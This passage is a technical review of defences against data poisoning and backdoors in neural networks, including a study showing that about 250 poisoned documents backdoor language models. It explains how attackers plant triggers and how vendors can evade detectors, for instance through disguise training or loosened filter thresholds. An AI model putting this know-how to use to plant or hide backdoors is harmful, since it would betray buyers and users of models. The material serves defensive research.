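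Later studies of such defences differ on whether the defender has clean data to start from. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) gives the defender a starting set that the attacker cannot corrupt. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) instead has the defender calculate the centres from the contaminated data, as someone with only crowdsourced data would have to.

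Even when the defence used the true centres, poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate on a set of 25,000 IMDB reviews from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, and the SVM's only input is which of them appear in each review. Steinhardt and colleagues suggest that the many irrelevant words give an attacker room to build harmful reviews that stay close to the centre. User reviews are a typical kind of crowdsourced data, so this result is more worrying for this type of filter than the results on digits and photographs.

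### Training the detector with differential privacy

If the defender can't remove the poison, another option is to limit how much any few samples can influence the detector. Du, Jia and Song (2019), in *Robust Anomaly Detection and Backdoor Attack Detection via Differential Privacy*, borrow a technique designed to protect people whose records appear in a dataset. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets d and d′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

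Pr[M(d) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε)·Pr[M(d′) ∈ S] + δ

When ε and δ are small, adding or removing one record hardly changes the probability of any result. This hides whether a particular person's record was in the data and keeps one poisoned sample from changing the detector much.

To train a neural network in this way, the defender changes each training step:

1. Calculate the gradient for each sample, meaning the direction and size of the change to the weights that the sample calls for.
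2. Shorten any gradient that is longer than a fixed limit. This is called clipping.
3. Add up the gradients, add random noise and update the weights. The parameter σ sets the amount of noise.

Du and colleagues tested the method on an autoencoder, which detects anomalies by how badly it reconstructs them. They replaced between 0.1% and 10% of the 60,000 MNIST training images with pictures of letters in various fonts, then tested the autoencoder on 10,000 new digits and 1,000 new letters. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which summarises the share of rejections that are correct across detection rates and is 100% for a perfect detector.

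| Letters in the training data | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise, σ = 5 | Clipping and noise, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.77% | 99.83% | 99.49% | 97.77% |
| 0.5% | 98.81% | 99.69% | 99.52% | 98.20% |
| 5% | 88.18% | 87.91% | 98.04% | 98.20% |
| 10% | 68.14% | 74.74% | 95.41% | 97.46% |

Contamination below 1% did little harm even without added noise. At 5% and 10%, ordinary training suffered badly, and training with noise recovered most of the lost performance. The best amount of noise depends on the contamination rate, which the defender usually does not know. With σ = 10, the autoencoder did worse than an ordinary one when only 0.1% of the images were letters, and with σ = 50 it did not train properly. Setting σ = 5 worked reasonably well at every contamination rate.

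The letters replaced the whole image, as the printed 4s did in 2017, so these results do not show that the autoencoder would detect a small patch. One image in eleven was a letter in this test, and the scores would be lower if anomalies were rarer.

The formal guarantee weakens quickly as the number of poisoned samples grows, because the factor exp(ε) becomes roughly exp(c·ε) for c samples. Du and colleagues prove a lower bound on the difference between the detector's average error on outliers and on normal data, but the bound is above zero only if c·ε is less than about 0.4. With 6,000 letters in the training data, ε would have to be below 0.00007, which is far stricter than privacy researchers normally attempt. The good results at 10% contamination are therefore experimental, and the theorem does not explain them.

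The main cost is time. Du and colleagues report that one pass through the training data took up to 80 times as long.

A trainer who uses the same method on the classifier may not need the filter to catch the trigger. In a second experiment, Du and colleagues added a backdoor to a digit classifier by inverting four pixels in the corner of some training images and changing their labels. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack success rate was 97.1% after ordinary training and 0.35% with clipping alone. Clipping lowered accuracy on clean digits from 98.95% to 97.84%, and adding noise to it made little difference. The result is encouraging because the 2017 filters would probably miss a corner trigger like this one, but Du and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the clipping. A buyer of a trained network cannot use this defence, because the vendor controls the training.

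### A fixed number of poisoned samples

Experiments like these describe contamination as a percentage. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that for large language models the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) to predict the next word in text, and gave larger models proportionally more text, as is usual. The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

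With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents it did not work. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. They taught Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. The attack needed about as many poisoned samples with 100,000 clean samples as with 1,000. Fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, so this case resembles crowdsourcing.

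Souly and colleagues tested a few simple backdoors and did not check whether those planted during pretraining survive later safety training. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the backdoors. They did not study image classifiers or input filters, where the number of poisoned examples needed could be quite different.

If the number of poisoned samples stays roughly constant, the contamination rate falls towards zero as datasets grow. Defences that assume a minimum rate, or expect poisoned samples to form a sizeable cluster, will then fail on large datasets. A trainer who discards the most unusual 5% of the data would have to throw away 13 billion of the largest model's 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text) to remove about 420,000 poisoned ones, and would succeed only if the poison looked unusual. Souly and colleagues call for defences that work at scale against a constant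 number of poisoned samples. Differential privacy's guarantee does depend on the number of poisoned samples rather than their share, but training that takes up to 80 times as long would be very expensive for a model with billions of parameters.

If the contamination rate is very low, a defender with an enormous dataset could build a filter from a small random sample that is very probably clean. At 0.00016%, a random sample of 3,000 items has only about a 0.5% chance of containing any poison, if poisoned and clean items are of similar length. A filter that learned from the entire dataset would train on every poisoned item. Sampling would not provide clean data in the case of the 864 printed 4s, because at 1.4% a sample of 3,000 images would contain about 43 of them.

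## Model marketplaces: when the buyer has no independent data

Someone who downloads a trained model often gets no data with it, not even a contaminated crowdsourced set. The file contains the network's weights, and the accompanying page may describe the training data without providing it. Abad and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect people who download models from Hugging Face to have clean training data. They found that nearly 60% of the defences in their review are meant for use after training. The buyer has to find data elsewhere, and the source determines how useful a filter built from that data is.

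### Four starting points

| What the buyer holds | Filters that the buyer can build | Whom the buyer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| No data | None of those described so far | The vendor, or whoever inspects the model |
| The seller's sample data | All of them, given enough samples and labels | The vendor |
| Unlabelled inputs from the buyer's own use | One-class SVM, isolation forest, autoencoder, CLEANN, and TED++ with labels from the suspect network | Everyone who could submit inputs during the collection |
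| An independent labelled set | All of them | Whoever collected and labelled the data |

CLEANN and TED++ also need the network's activations, so a buyer who can only submit inputs and read labels can't use either.

A buyer with no data has nothing to compare a new input with. A few detectors need only queries to the model, but otherwise the buyer must inspect the model or rely on someone else's inspection. For some tasks, data is easy to collect. The buyer of a road-sign network could photograph five examples of each common sign in a few days, which is enough to run TED++ but not to certify a low false positive rate. The buyer of a network that reads medical scans may have no similar way to get data.

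Inputs from the buyer's own system take time to collect. A camera at a door that 200 people use each day needs 15 days to record 3,000 photographs, about the number needed to certify a false positive rate of 0.1%. If the new network already controls the door, it runs without a filter for those 15 days. The attacker could also contaminate the collection by submitting triggered inputs. With TED++, the suspect network would give these inputs the target label, and the filter would then treat them as trusted examples of that class.

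Photographs the buyer recorded before choosing a vendor are safer, because an attacker had little reason to submit triggers to a system that did not yet contain the backdoor. Some may still show the trigger by chance, for example if it is a pair of black-framed glasses.

A buyer with an independent labelled dataset has the widest choice. Without one, the buyer can use the 2017 filter only by relying on labels from the vendor or the suspect network. A buyer whose dataset is very large may not need to purchase a network at all. If the dataset is small, the buyer will probably choose a filter such as TED++, which relies on the suspect network's activations, and the vendor may have shaped those.

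### Why the seller's data are not independent evidence

Suppose a vendor supplies 1,000 validation images, and the model labels 98% of them correctly. How much this should reassure the buyer depends on how likely a malicious vendor was to produce the same result:

odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before × P(pass | backdoor) / P(pass | no backdoor)

A malicious vendor who chooses both the model and the images can make sure that the model passes. A backdoored model is then about as likely to pass as a clean one, so a buyer who thought that one such model in 100 had a backdoor should still think so after a pass. If the buyer had an independent test that half of all backdoored models failed and nearly all clean ones passed, a pass would lower the estimate to about one in 200.

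Building a filter from the vendor's images has the same weakness, because the vendor can test triggers on nearly the same filter in advance. The vendor can also loosen the filter without putting any triggers in the data. Suppose the buyer sets the threshold to reject the 1% of the 1,000 images with the highest anomaly scores. If the vendor has included 20 odd but harmless pictures that all score higher than the triggered inputs, the threshold will fall among those 20, and every triggered input will pass. The pictures might show signs in fog or half hidden by branches, which a buyer would probably welcome as evidence of a varied dataset.

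Some vendors offer the training set, which the buyer could in principle search for poison, but the vendor may have trained the model on different data. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) rule out activation clustering because a customer cannot trust a server's claim about the data it used. If the vendor supplies a clean substitute, activation clustering will find no poisoned cluster in it.

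The seller's data are much more useful when the seller is honest and someone else is the attacker. For example, a contributor may have poisoned the training data, while the seller collected the validation images separately. Or someone may have altered the model after the seller uploaded it. In that case, validation images that the seller sends directly to the buyer are independent of the attacker. The buyer could also ask the seller for the original file's cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and compare it with the hash of the download.

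### Public benchmarks

A public benchmark is a convenient source of labelled data that the vendor did not choose. Many researchers have used the well-known ones, so secret tampering with the standard copy is unlikely, but some copies are less safe. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes a weakness that Will Pearce presented at a security conference in 2023. Some large collections, such as ImageNet, are distributed as files on many web domains. When a domain's registration expires, an attacker can buy it and replace the images, and developers who still trust the address will download the replacements.

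Even an unaltered benchmark may differ from the inputs the buyer's system will receive. A filter trained on MNIST's centred digits may reject ordinary digits from a scanner that positions them differently. For face recognition, the classes themselves differ, because no public collection contains labelled photographs of the buyer's employees at the buyer's door. The buyer can measure the resulting false positives only with inputs from the actual system. Once the buyer has those inputs, building the filter from them may be simpler, with the benchmark kept for comparing methods.

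A benchmark prevents the vendor from choosing the images, but not from downloading them and testing triggers on them.

### What TrojAI found about inspecting acquired models

A buyer without suitable data can try to test the model for a backdoor before using it. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to develop such tests, and work began in 2020. In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues explain that it concentrated on finished models because many organisations get theirs from vendors or open repositories and see little or nothing of the training data.

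The evaluation teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams submitted programs that estimated the probability that a model had a backdoor, and NIST ran these programs on models that the researchers had never seen. Most of the successful programs used one of two approaches.

Weight analysis looks for statistical peculiarities in a model's weights. It needs no inputs, but it does need a collection of other models, some clean and some backdoored, from which to learn the difference. The four image-classification rounds of 2020 and early 2021 each supplied at least 1,000 models for this purpose. The approach worked best on small models with such a reference set, and Reese and colleagues report that it became much less effective on large ones.

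Trigger inversion, which tries to reconstruct the trigger as Neural Cleanse does, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme, but it takes far more computation. One team's program, ODSCAN, examines networks that locate objects in photographs, using only a few clean images. In the team's own tests on 594 models, its average accuracy was 0.94, against 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification. It took a few hundred seconds per model, while some of the older methods took 50 hours on average.

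These results suggest that a buyer with very few images could get useful help from an organisation with plenty of reference models and computing power. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated testing team or use a certification body. They describe detection with little data as theoretically very challenging, although most teams adapted their methods to it. One of the more successful methods trains several "student" networks to imitate the suspect network, then looks for differences between the students and the original.

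False positives were a problem throughout. Some clean models learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that an attacker could exploit much as they would a planted trigger. ODSCAN found that patches could change the output of clean models more than 50% of the time, while the triggers recovered from backdoored models often worked only 50–70% of the time. A recovered patch's success rate is therefore often not enough to distinguish a backdoor from a natural weakness, so ODSCAN also has to use the network's confidence.

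The detectors also tended to overfit the models their developers had tuned them on. In one round with large language models, the best programs from four teams scored a perfect AUROC of 1.0, on a test set of only 12 models. When the evaluators then tried these programs on models whose triggers worked less than 95% of the time, some did much worse, and the weakest result was close to random guessing. In a question-answering round, by contrast, the median fall in AUROC for weaker backdoors was less than 0.05.

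A vendor who expects an inspection can make a backdoor harder to detect. Jia and colleagues lowered the learning rate that their simulated attacker used on triggered images, so that each image changed the weights less. At a hundredth of the normal rate, Neural Cleanse missed half of the backdoored models. Buyers therefore have reason to screen inputs even when an inspection finds nothing, and Reese and colleagues recommend filtering at the time of use as one of several safeguards.

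### Malicious models on public hubs

Reports of malicious models on public repositories can refer to backdoored models or to model files that contain malicious program code. Some file formats allow a model file to include code, which the computer runs when it loads the model. An attacker can use this to steal passwords or take control of the machine. Reese and colleagues cite such files, found on a model repository, as a method that attackers are using today. An input filter gives no protection against this attack, because the code runs before the network receives any input. The buyer needs to scan the file or use a format that stores only weights.

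A model file with a learned backdoor contains only weights and is harmless to load. The danger comes when a triggered input arrives, which is when a filter can help. In a January 2026 report, Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild" and that most publicly disclosed cases of model poisoning were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. In one demonstration, PoisonGPT, researchers showed that a misspelt name could trick people into downloading a tampered model.

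The programme also ran its detectors on models from public repositories and identified no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. This is some evidence that such attacks are rare, but it is not strong, given how the same detectors performed on weaker backdoors. If such attacks are rare, a real case would also be hard to confirm. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, a detector that catches 94% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 6% of clean ones will be right about only 1.5% of the models it flags.

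Attackers have ways to put a backdoor into a model that people already trust. Researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems that gave them unauthorised access to public and private models. Reese and colleagues note that an attacker could have used such flaws to alter models.

### Giving the same training job to several contractors

If the buyer can't verify a model's training data, another option is to verify how the provider trained it. Jia and colleagues consider a client who has a dataset but not enough computing power, and pays a cloud provider to train a network. The client chooses the data, the network's design, the starting weights and the training procedure. A dishonest provider can ignore all of these and return a backdoored network.

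Their method divides the training into short stages and has several providers repeat some of them:

1. A main provider trains the network and returns the weights after each stage.
2. For some stages, chosen at random, the client sends the same starting weights and instructions to the other providers.
3. The client measures how differently each pair of returned networks behaves.
4. Honest providers have done the same job, so their networks should be very similar. The client looks for the tightest cluster of distances between networks and uses a statistical test to check whether the main provider's distances fit it.

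The choice of distance measure matters because a malicious provider can keep its weights close to the honest ones by training slowly on the triggered data. Jia and colleagues therefore prefer a measure called Zest, which hides parts of some reference images and compares how the networks' outputs change. They also tested attackers who knew about Zest and trained their backdoored networks to imitate a clean one on partly hidden images. None of these networks came close enough to the honest ones to escape detection.

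In the main experiments, eight honest and eight malicious providers took part in each of 15 runs. The method classified 239 of the 240 providers correctly, or 99.6%. It caught all 120 malicious providers and wrongly flagged one honest one. The malicious providers used the same eight attacks in each run, so the 120 malicious cases cover only eight attacks.

The client needs enough honest providers, but doesn't need to know which ones they are. The standard test needed about six honest providers to exceed 95% accuracy, whether there were eight providers in total or 22. The method also assumes that the malicious providers don't cooperate. If they all return the same backdoored network and are at least as numerous as the honest ones, the client may mistake their cluster for the honest one.

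Let T be the number of steps in the full training run, k the number in each stage, m the number of stages that the client checks and n the number of providers. An attacker who manages to plant a backdoor in a single step is caught with probability of about

m·k / T

and the extra training, as a multiple of the original job, is

(n − 1) × m·k / T

With 12 providers, a 50% chance of catching such an attacker therefore adds 5.5 times the original training cost. This case is pessimistic because networks tend to forget a backdoor unless training keeps reinforcing it. If the attacker has to tamper with half of the stages, checking five at random gives about a 97% chance of including a tampered one. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, with 45 stages, these checks would add about 1.2 times the original cost. The client must also pay for the comparisons.

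Replication can't detect poison in the client's own dataset. If a contributor has put triggered images in it, all the honest providers will train the same backdoor into their networks, and comparing the networks won't reveal it. Replication also doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model, because the client must have the training data and be involved from the start. The client could also use those data to build an input filter, which would give some protection if a provider evaded the check.

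### Mystery shopping

An authority could instead test providers on behalf of all their customers. In *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025) imagine a consumer-protection agency that poses as a customer, sends a provider a clean dataset and full training instructions, and then checks the network the provider returns.

They look for semantic backdoors, in which the trigger is a whole class of natural images, like the spy's face in the example from Liu and colleagues. One of their networks, trained on CIFAR-10, labels pictures of fruit and vegetables "horse". The networks also assigned many of the target classes to other kinds of unfamiliar images that the attacker had not used in training. This is encouraging for input filters, which are meant to reject unfamiliar images.

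The authority first trains 14 clean networks and 14 backdoored ones of its own. It then measures how far the provider's network is from each of the clean ones, by comparing the scores that the networks give each label on a set of images. If the median distance exceeds a threshold, the authority concludes that the network has a backdoor. The threshold is the one that best separates the authority's own clean and backdoored networks, according to

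J = share of backdoored networks caught − share of clean networks wrongly flagged

J is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for random guessing. With ordinary training, the best version of the method scored 0.86 on both CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The best score rose to 1 on both with adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small changes to its inputs. The authority can choose the task, so it can ask for adversarial training. On a dataset of faces, the best score with ordinary training was 0.71. Each score comes from only 28 networks, so even a score of 1 is statistically compatible with a true J of 0.80.

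Providers who know the method can make it less reliable. Berta and colleagues simulated providers who first trained a clean network, then trained the backdoored one to give similar scores on clean images. On 25 clean and 25 backdoored networks, 15 of them disguised this way, the best J was 0.72, or 43 correct decisions out of 50. The authority needed 180 reference networks instead of 28 to get this result, although the average with 28 was only slightly lower, at 0.68. It also had to compare the networks on artificial images, generated from the suspect network to resemble possible triggers. With ordinary test images and 180 reference networks, J was 0.48.

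Berta and colleagues estimate that preparing the reference networks takes about 100 times as much computation as training a single network. The authority can then reuse them for any number of purchases, as long as the task stays secret. It must also hide its identity, because a provider who recognises the test can train an honest network for it. A provider who trains for less time than agreed to save money may fail the test without having planted a backdoor.

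A good result is evidence about the provider's general conduct, but not about the particular network a customer bought. If a provider put backdoors in one network in 1,000 at random, an authority that bought 100 networks would have less than a 10% chance of receiving a backdoored one. If the provider targeted a single customer, the authority would never receive one. The method also can't test a network trained on private data, including any downloaded model whose training data are not public, because the authority needs the same data to train its reference networks.

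## Screening without a trusted dataset

A defender without trusted data must rely on an assumption about how attacks behave. One approach searches the untrusted data for samples that share a label but produce different activations, and another tries to pick out a small subset that is very probably clean. Both clean the training data, so they don't help a buyer who has only the finished model. A third approach screens each input at the time of use. It alters the input or the network and checks how the prediction changes, because triggers and ordinary features may respond differently.

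### Splitting each class in two

Chen and colleagues, who had objected to the amount of trusted data behind the 2017 defences, designed activation clustering to need none. Once the trainer has trained a network on the untrusted data and recorded its last-layer activations for every sample, three steps remain for each label:

1. Reduce each record to ten numbers with independent component analysis, a statistical method that breaks data down into components that vary independently of one another.
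2. Split the records into two clusters with k-means. This method places two centres among the records, assigns each record to the nearer one, and moves the centres until the assignments stop changing.
3. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

The first of these steps is there because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions grows.

When 10% of each MNIST class was poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned digits from legitimate ones with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels reached only 58.6%. On road signs, activation clustering made no mistakes when 15% or 33% of the class was poisoned. It also made no mistakes on film reviews, where the attacker had added the word "travelerthehorse" to positive reviews and labelled them negative.

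A varied class might instead split along its natural variation. To test this, Chen and colleagues merged the 7s, 8s and 9s into one class and poisoned it with 4s, 5s and 6s. Accuracy was still 99.9%. They suggest that the network had to learn to tell a 4 from a 7, but not a 7 from an 8, since those shared a label.

### Deciding which cluster is poisoned

K-means always produces two clusters, even for a clean class, so the last step needs a separate test. Chen and colleagues tried three tests on ten classes, each in a clean and a poisoned version.

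The simplest test compares the sizes of the clusters. Clean classes tended to split fairly evenly, while a class with 15% poison split 15/85. The trainer sets an upper limit on the share of a class that an attacker could have poisoned, and treats any cluster smaller than that limit as poison. But two clean classes split 30/70, and a class of warning signs with 30% poison split 29/71, so size alone could not have distinguished them. The test also requires poison to be a minority of the class. If an attacker puts enough poison in a small class to outnumber its legitimate samples, the trainer will discard the legitimate ones.

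The silhouette score measures how well two clusters fit the data, and a high score suggests poison. The clean classes scored between 0.07 and 0.11 and the poisoned ones between 0.09 and 0.33. A threshold of 0.12 would have caught eight of the ten poisoned classes with no false alarms. Chen and colleagues say that each class scored higher when poisoned, but the warning-sign class scored 0.09 both clean and poisoned. They acknowledge that the trainer would ideally use clean data to find out what score to expect.

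The most reliable test, exclusionary reclassification, removes a cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed samples. The score is

l / p

where l is the number of removed samples that get their original label and p is the number that get the most common other label. A stop sign with a sticker, labelled "speed limit", should go back to being a stop sign once the network has not trained on any such stickers. A score below 1 therefore indicates poison. All ten poisoned classes scored 0.13 or less, and all the clean ones scored at least 3.5.

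This test needs no clean data, but it requires another round of training. It would also miss poisoned samples with correct labels, because the new network would give those samples their original labels and their scores would be high.

Once the trainer has found the poisoned samples, repairing the network takes fairly little computation. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their correct labels and continued training on them for 14 passes, compared with 80 passes through the full dataset to retrain from scratch. The error rate on a mixture of clean and triggered digits fell from about a third to less than 2% for every class.

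### Fainter triggers and smaller networks

A later test was less favourable. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, ran 18 attacks on CIFAR-10 with triggers that people would not easily notice. Some changed the whole image very slightly, and others changed only a few pixels. Poisoned images made up roughly 10% of the target class. They gave the activation-clustering defence the attacker's target class, so it only had to find the poisoned images.

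With a wide network, activation clustering found 92% of the poisoned images on average and wrongly removed 5% of the class's clean images. With a more compact network, it found 72% and wrongly removed 31%. In the worst case it found only 23%. The two networks were almost equally accurate on clean images, so a trainer would have had no obvious sign that activation clustering worked much worse with the compact one.

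To get the best detection without false alarms, Xiang and colleagues also had to set different silhouette thresholds, 0.52 for the wide network and 0.29 for the compact one. Both are far above the 0.10 to 0.15 that Chen and colleagues had suggested. Xiang and colleagues could choose these values because they knew which training sets were clean, which a defender without trusted data would not know.

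Their own method avoids this problem by comparing classes with one another. For each pair of classes, such as "cat" and "dog", it searches for a small pattern. Adding the pattern to images labelled "cat" should make the network classify at least 95% of them as dogs, and subtracting it from images labelled "dog" should change the network's classification of as many as possible. If some of the "dogs" are really cats with a trigger, subtracting the trigger makes the network classify them as cats. Clean pairs of classes usually require a much larger pattern, so an unusually small one suggests an attack. A statistical test identifies unusually small patterns by comparing them with those for the other target classes.

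This method detected all 18 attacks on both networks and gave one false alarm on 12 networks trained on clean data. After the researchers removed the suspect images and retrained, the attack success rate was at most 4.9%. The method depends on the trigger being a small, fixed pattern that the attacker adds to images. If the trigger is a spy's face or a style of printed digit, there is no such pattern to subtract.

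In every test by Chen and colleagues, at least 10% of the target class was poisoned. With a much smaller share, k-means may well split the class along some natural difference and leave the poison scattered within a large cluster. This is a serious limitation for large datasets if an attack needs a roughly fixed number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed share, as it did in the experiments on language models.

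A trainer could use the data left after cleaning to build an input filter, but some poison would probably remain. Based on the average results for the wide network, poison would make up about 0.9% of the target class. Some detectors fail when only one of their 100 trusted samples is poisoned.

### Picking out a clean subset

A trainer who wants a trusted dataset for a filter needs to find only a few hundred or a few thousand clean samples, rather than all the poison, and can leave out any sample that is doubtful. The important measure is therefore precision, the share of the selected samples that are clean. Zeng and colleagues note that some defences work well with a clean set smaller than 1% of the training data.

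They first tried selecting the samples that ordinary outlier detectors rated most normal. This often did worse than choosing at random. One detector used the poisoned network to reconstruct a typical image of each class and chose the training images closest to it. In a test with Narcissus, the attack that leaves labels correct, this detector had a precision of zero, compared with 90% for random selection. The network had presumably learned the trigger as a typical feature of the class.

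Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, relies on a difference between clean and poisoned data. A network trained only on clean samples should predict poisoned ones badly, because it has learned neither the trigger nor the false labels. The method therefore looks for the division of the dataset for which training on one part gives the worst predictions on the other:

1. Give each sample a weight that represents how likely it is to belong to one of the two parts.
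2. Train a network using these weights and measure its errors on the other part.
3. Adjust the weights to increase those errors, and repeat.
4. Run the process on several randomly altered versions of the samples, combine the weights, and select the samples that appear most likely to be clean.

The continuous weights make the search practical because a computer can adjust them a little at a time instead of trying all 2^50,000 possible divisions of a 50,000-sample dataset.

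In tests on four datasets with twelve attack settings, Zeng and colleagues report 100% precision against a wide range of attacks. Other defences did about as well with the selected samples as with randomly chosen clean samples, and sometimes better.

Meta-Sift requires poisoned samples to be hard to predict from clean ones, but some legitimate samples are hard to predict too. If only a few hundred of a dataset's road signs were photographed at night, a network trained on the daytime images may perform poorly on the night ones. Meta-Sift might then leave out the night images, and a filter built from its selection would tend to reject signs photographed at night. The selection's precision would still be 100%, since all the selected images would be clean.

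### Using records of where data came from

A trainer can also judge samples by their source. In 2017, Nathalie Baracaldo and colleagues proposed a defence against general poisoning that uses provenance, the record of where each data point came from. Three of the four people who proposed this defence later worked with Chen on the activation clustering paper, which explains why the earlier method does not suit backdoors. The method judges data by their effect on the classifier's performance, but the trainer has no triggered test data to reveal a backdoor's effect. Chen and colleagues also consider it infeasible for deep networks because it requires so much retraining.

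Provenance records could still help the trainer find trusted data. If they show that the company's own staff took 3,000 of the photographs under supervision, those photographs may qualify as a trusted dataset. Records could also support activation clustering. If one contributor supplied 1% of the images in a class but 90% of a small, separate cluster, the trainer would have good reason to inspect that contributor's work. Both uses depend on records that the attacker cannot falsify. Even with reliable records, an attacker with hundreds of accounts could spread the poison so that no single source stands out.

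### Altering the input or the model

A buyer without the training data can test how stable a prediction is. *SCALE-UP* (2023) presents a filter that needs only the labels the network returns. The defender makes several copies of an input, multiplies all the pixel values in each copy by a different factor and runs the copies through the network. The score is

copies with the same label as the original / all copies

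When brightened, triggered images tend to keep their label more often than clean ones, so the filter rejects inputs with high scores. If the trigger is a white patch, one reason is that its pixels are already at their maximum value, so the patch stays the same while the rest of the picture washes out.

The filter would probably work poorly on MNIST. Multiplying the pixel values leaves the background at zero, and most of the ink is already close to white. A brightened 7 therefore looks almost the same as the original, and the network's prediction should not change, whether or not the image carries a trigger.

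SCALE-UP has one version for defenders with no clean data and another for those with a little. The version without clean data still needs a threshold. *Backdoor Attack with Invisible Triggers Based on Model Architecture Modification* (2024) reports a test with a threshold of 0.5, meaning the filter rejects an image if more than half of its copies keep their label. A defender can use that threshold without any data, but can't tell how many legitimate inputs it will reject. In that test, SCALE-UP gave very similar scores to 20 road-sign images with and without the trigger. The attack alters the network's structure, so it would suit a malicious vendor.

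*IBD-PSC* (2024) applies the same idea to the network instead of the image. Many networks contain batch-normalisation layers, which rescale activations using parameters learned in training. The defender amplifies these parameters in some of the layers and checks whether the network remains confident in its original prediction. Confidence tends to stay high for triggered images and drop for clean ones. The researchers tested the method against thirteen attacks and report that it also resists attackers who try to adapt to it. The method requires access to the weights, so a buyer who can only submit inputs can't use it.

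An algorithm chooses how many layers to amplify. If the amplification is too weak, clean predictions will remain stable too, and if it is too strong, triggered predictions will also fail. The direct way to find the right level is to test different levels on clean samples. A defender who has none must use a setting from another network and faces the same uncertainty as with SCALE-UP's threshold.

### Repairing images for object detection

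Rejecting an image is awkward for a system that needs a continuous view of the road. *ODPure* (Li Zeng, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes repairing images instead. The method protects object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. A backdoor in a detector can change an object's label, remove the object from the output or add an object that isn't there.

ODPure processes each image in four steps:

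1. Make 45 damaged copies, using 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, noise and artificial snow, at three strengths each.
2. Restore each copy with a diffusion model, a network that has learned to generate realistic images by removing noise.
3. Run the object detector on all the restored copies.
4. For each label, group boxes that nearly coincide. Discard boxes that have too little support from other copies, and keep the most confident box from each group.

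The method relies on triggers being affected unevenly by different kinds of image damage. Medium-strength blurring reduced the success rate of one disappearance attack from 99.9% to 34.5%, while changing the contrast had almost no effect. Every kind of damage made real objects harder to detect, but the effect varied less, so real objects should appear in more of the restored copies than false ones. About ten agreeing boxes are enough for the vote, even if they aren't a majority.

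Restoration is essential. Without it, disappearance attacks still succeeded 88% of the time on one set of photographs and 95% on another.

The researchers tested two object detectors on two datasets, with three kinds of trigger. Before the defence, attack success rates ranged from 50% to nearly 100%. The table gives the ranges after the defence.

| Attack | Chessboard pattern | Picture of a Poké Ball | Plain white patch |
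|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | 1.5–17.4% | 19.8–46.0% | 52.9–72.6% |
| Object disappears | 18.9–28.0% | 17.8–35.1% | 24.4–56.4% |
| False object appears | 0% | 6.7–29.2% | 37.0–57.0% |

The chessboard was larger than the other two triggers in the first two rows, but all three were the same size in the last row. The white patch was chosen to defeat ODPure, because a plain shape has little detail for blur or noise to destroy. According to the paper's main text, the defence reduced this trigger's success rate by over 60%, but the largest relative reduction in the full results is 56%. An attacker who knew about the defence could therefore keep a good chance of success with one of the simplest triggers.

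Accuracy on ordinary objects held up much better. In one wrong-label attack, the trigger cut a standard accuracy score from 52.8% to 0.4%, and ODPure restored it to 52.0%.

The defender needs no clean samples, but does need a restoration model that someone else has trained on a very large collection of images. The method relies on what that model learned about normal images, so the defender has to trust its maker. The voting settings also come from the researchers' experiments. Screening each image takes about 15 seconds on one graphics processor, which is far too slow for a moving car. Zeng, Duan and colleagues suggest using the method for now in offline safety audits and cloud checks, and expect faster diffusion models to reduce the delay.

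### How such methods did in independent tests

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, including Meta-Sift and SCALE-UP but not activation clustering or IBD-PSC. They used MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet-1K (over a million photographs in 1,000 classes), with four network designs and five attacks.

The experiments also included two other methods that look for structure in untrusted data. Spectral Signatures removes training samples whose activations lie unusually far along the main direction in which their class varies. Incompatibility clustering looks for groups of samples that do not help a network classify the rest. The table shows average attack success rates at four contamination rates, and accuracy when the data contained no poison.

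| Defence and dataset | 0.5% poison | 1% | 5% | 20% | Accuracy without poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Sift, CIFAR-100 | 8.3% | 22.7% | 47.5% | 68.3% | 12.6% |
| SCALE-UP, CIFAR-100 | 48.6% | 62.4% | 78.0% | 84.3% | 62.4% |
| Spectral Signatures, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 63.5% | 79.6% | 95.3% | 69.1% |
| Incompatibility clustering, CIFAR-100 | 55.9% | 65.7% | 80.0% | 95.1% | 69.2% |
| Meta-Sift, ImageNet-1K | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 70.9% |
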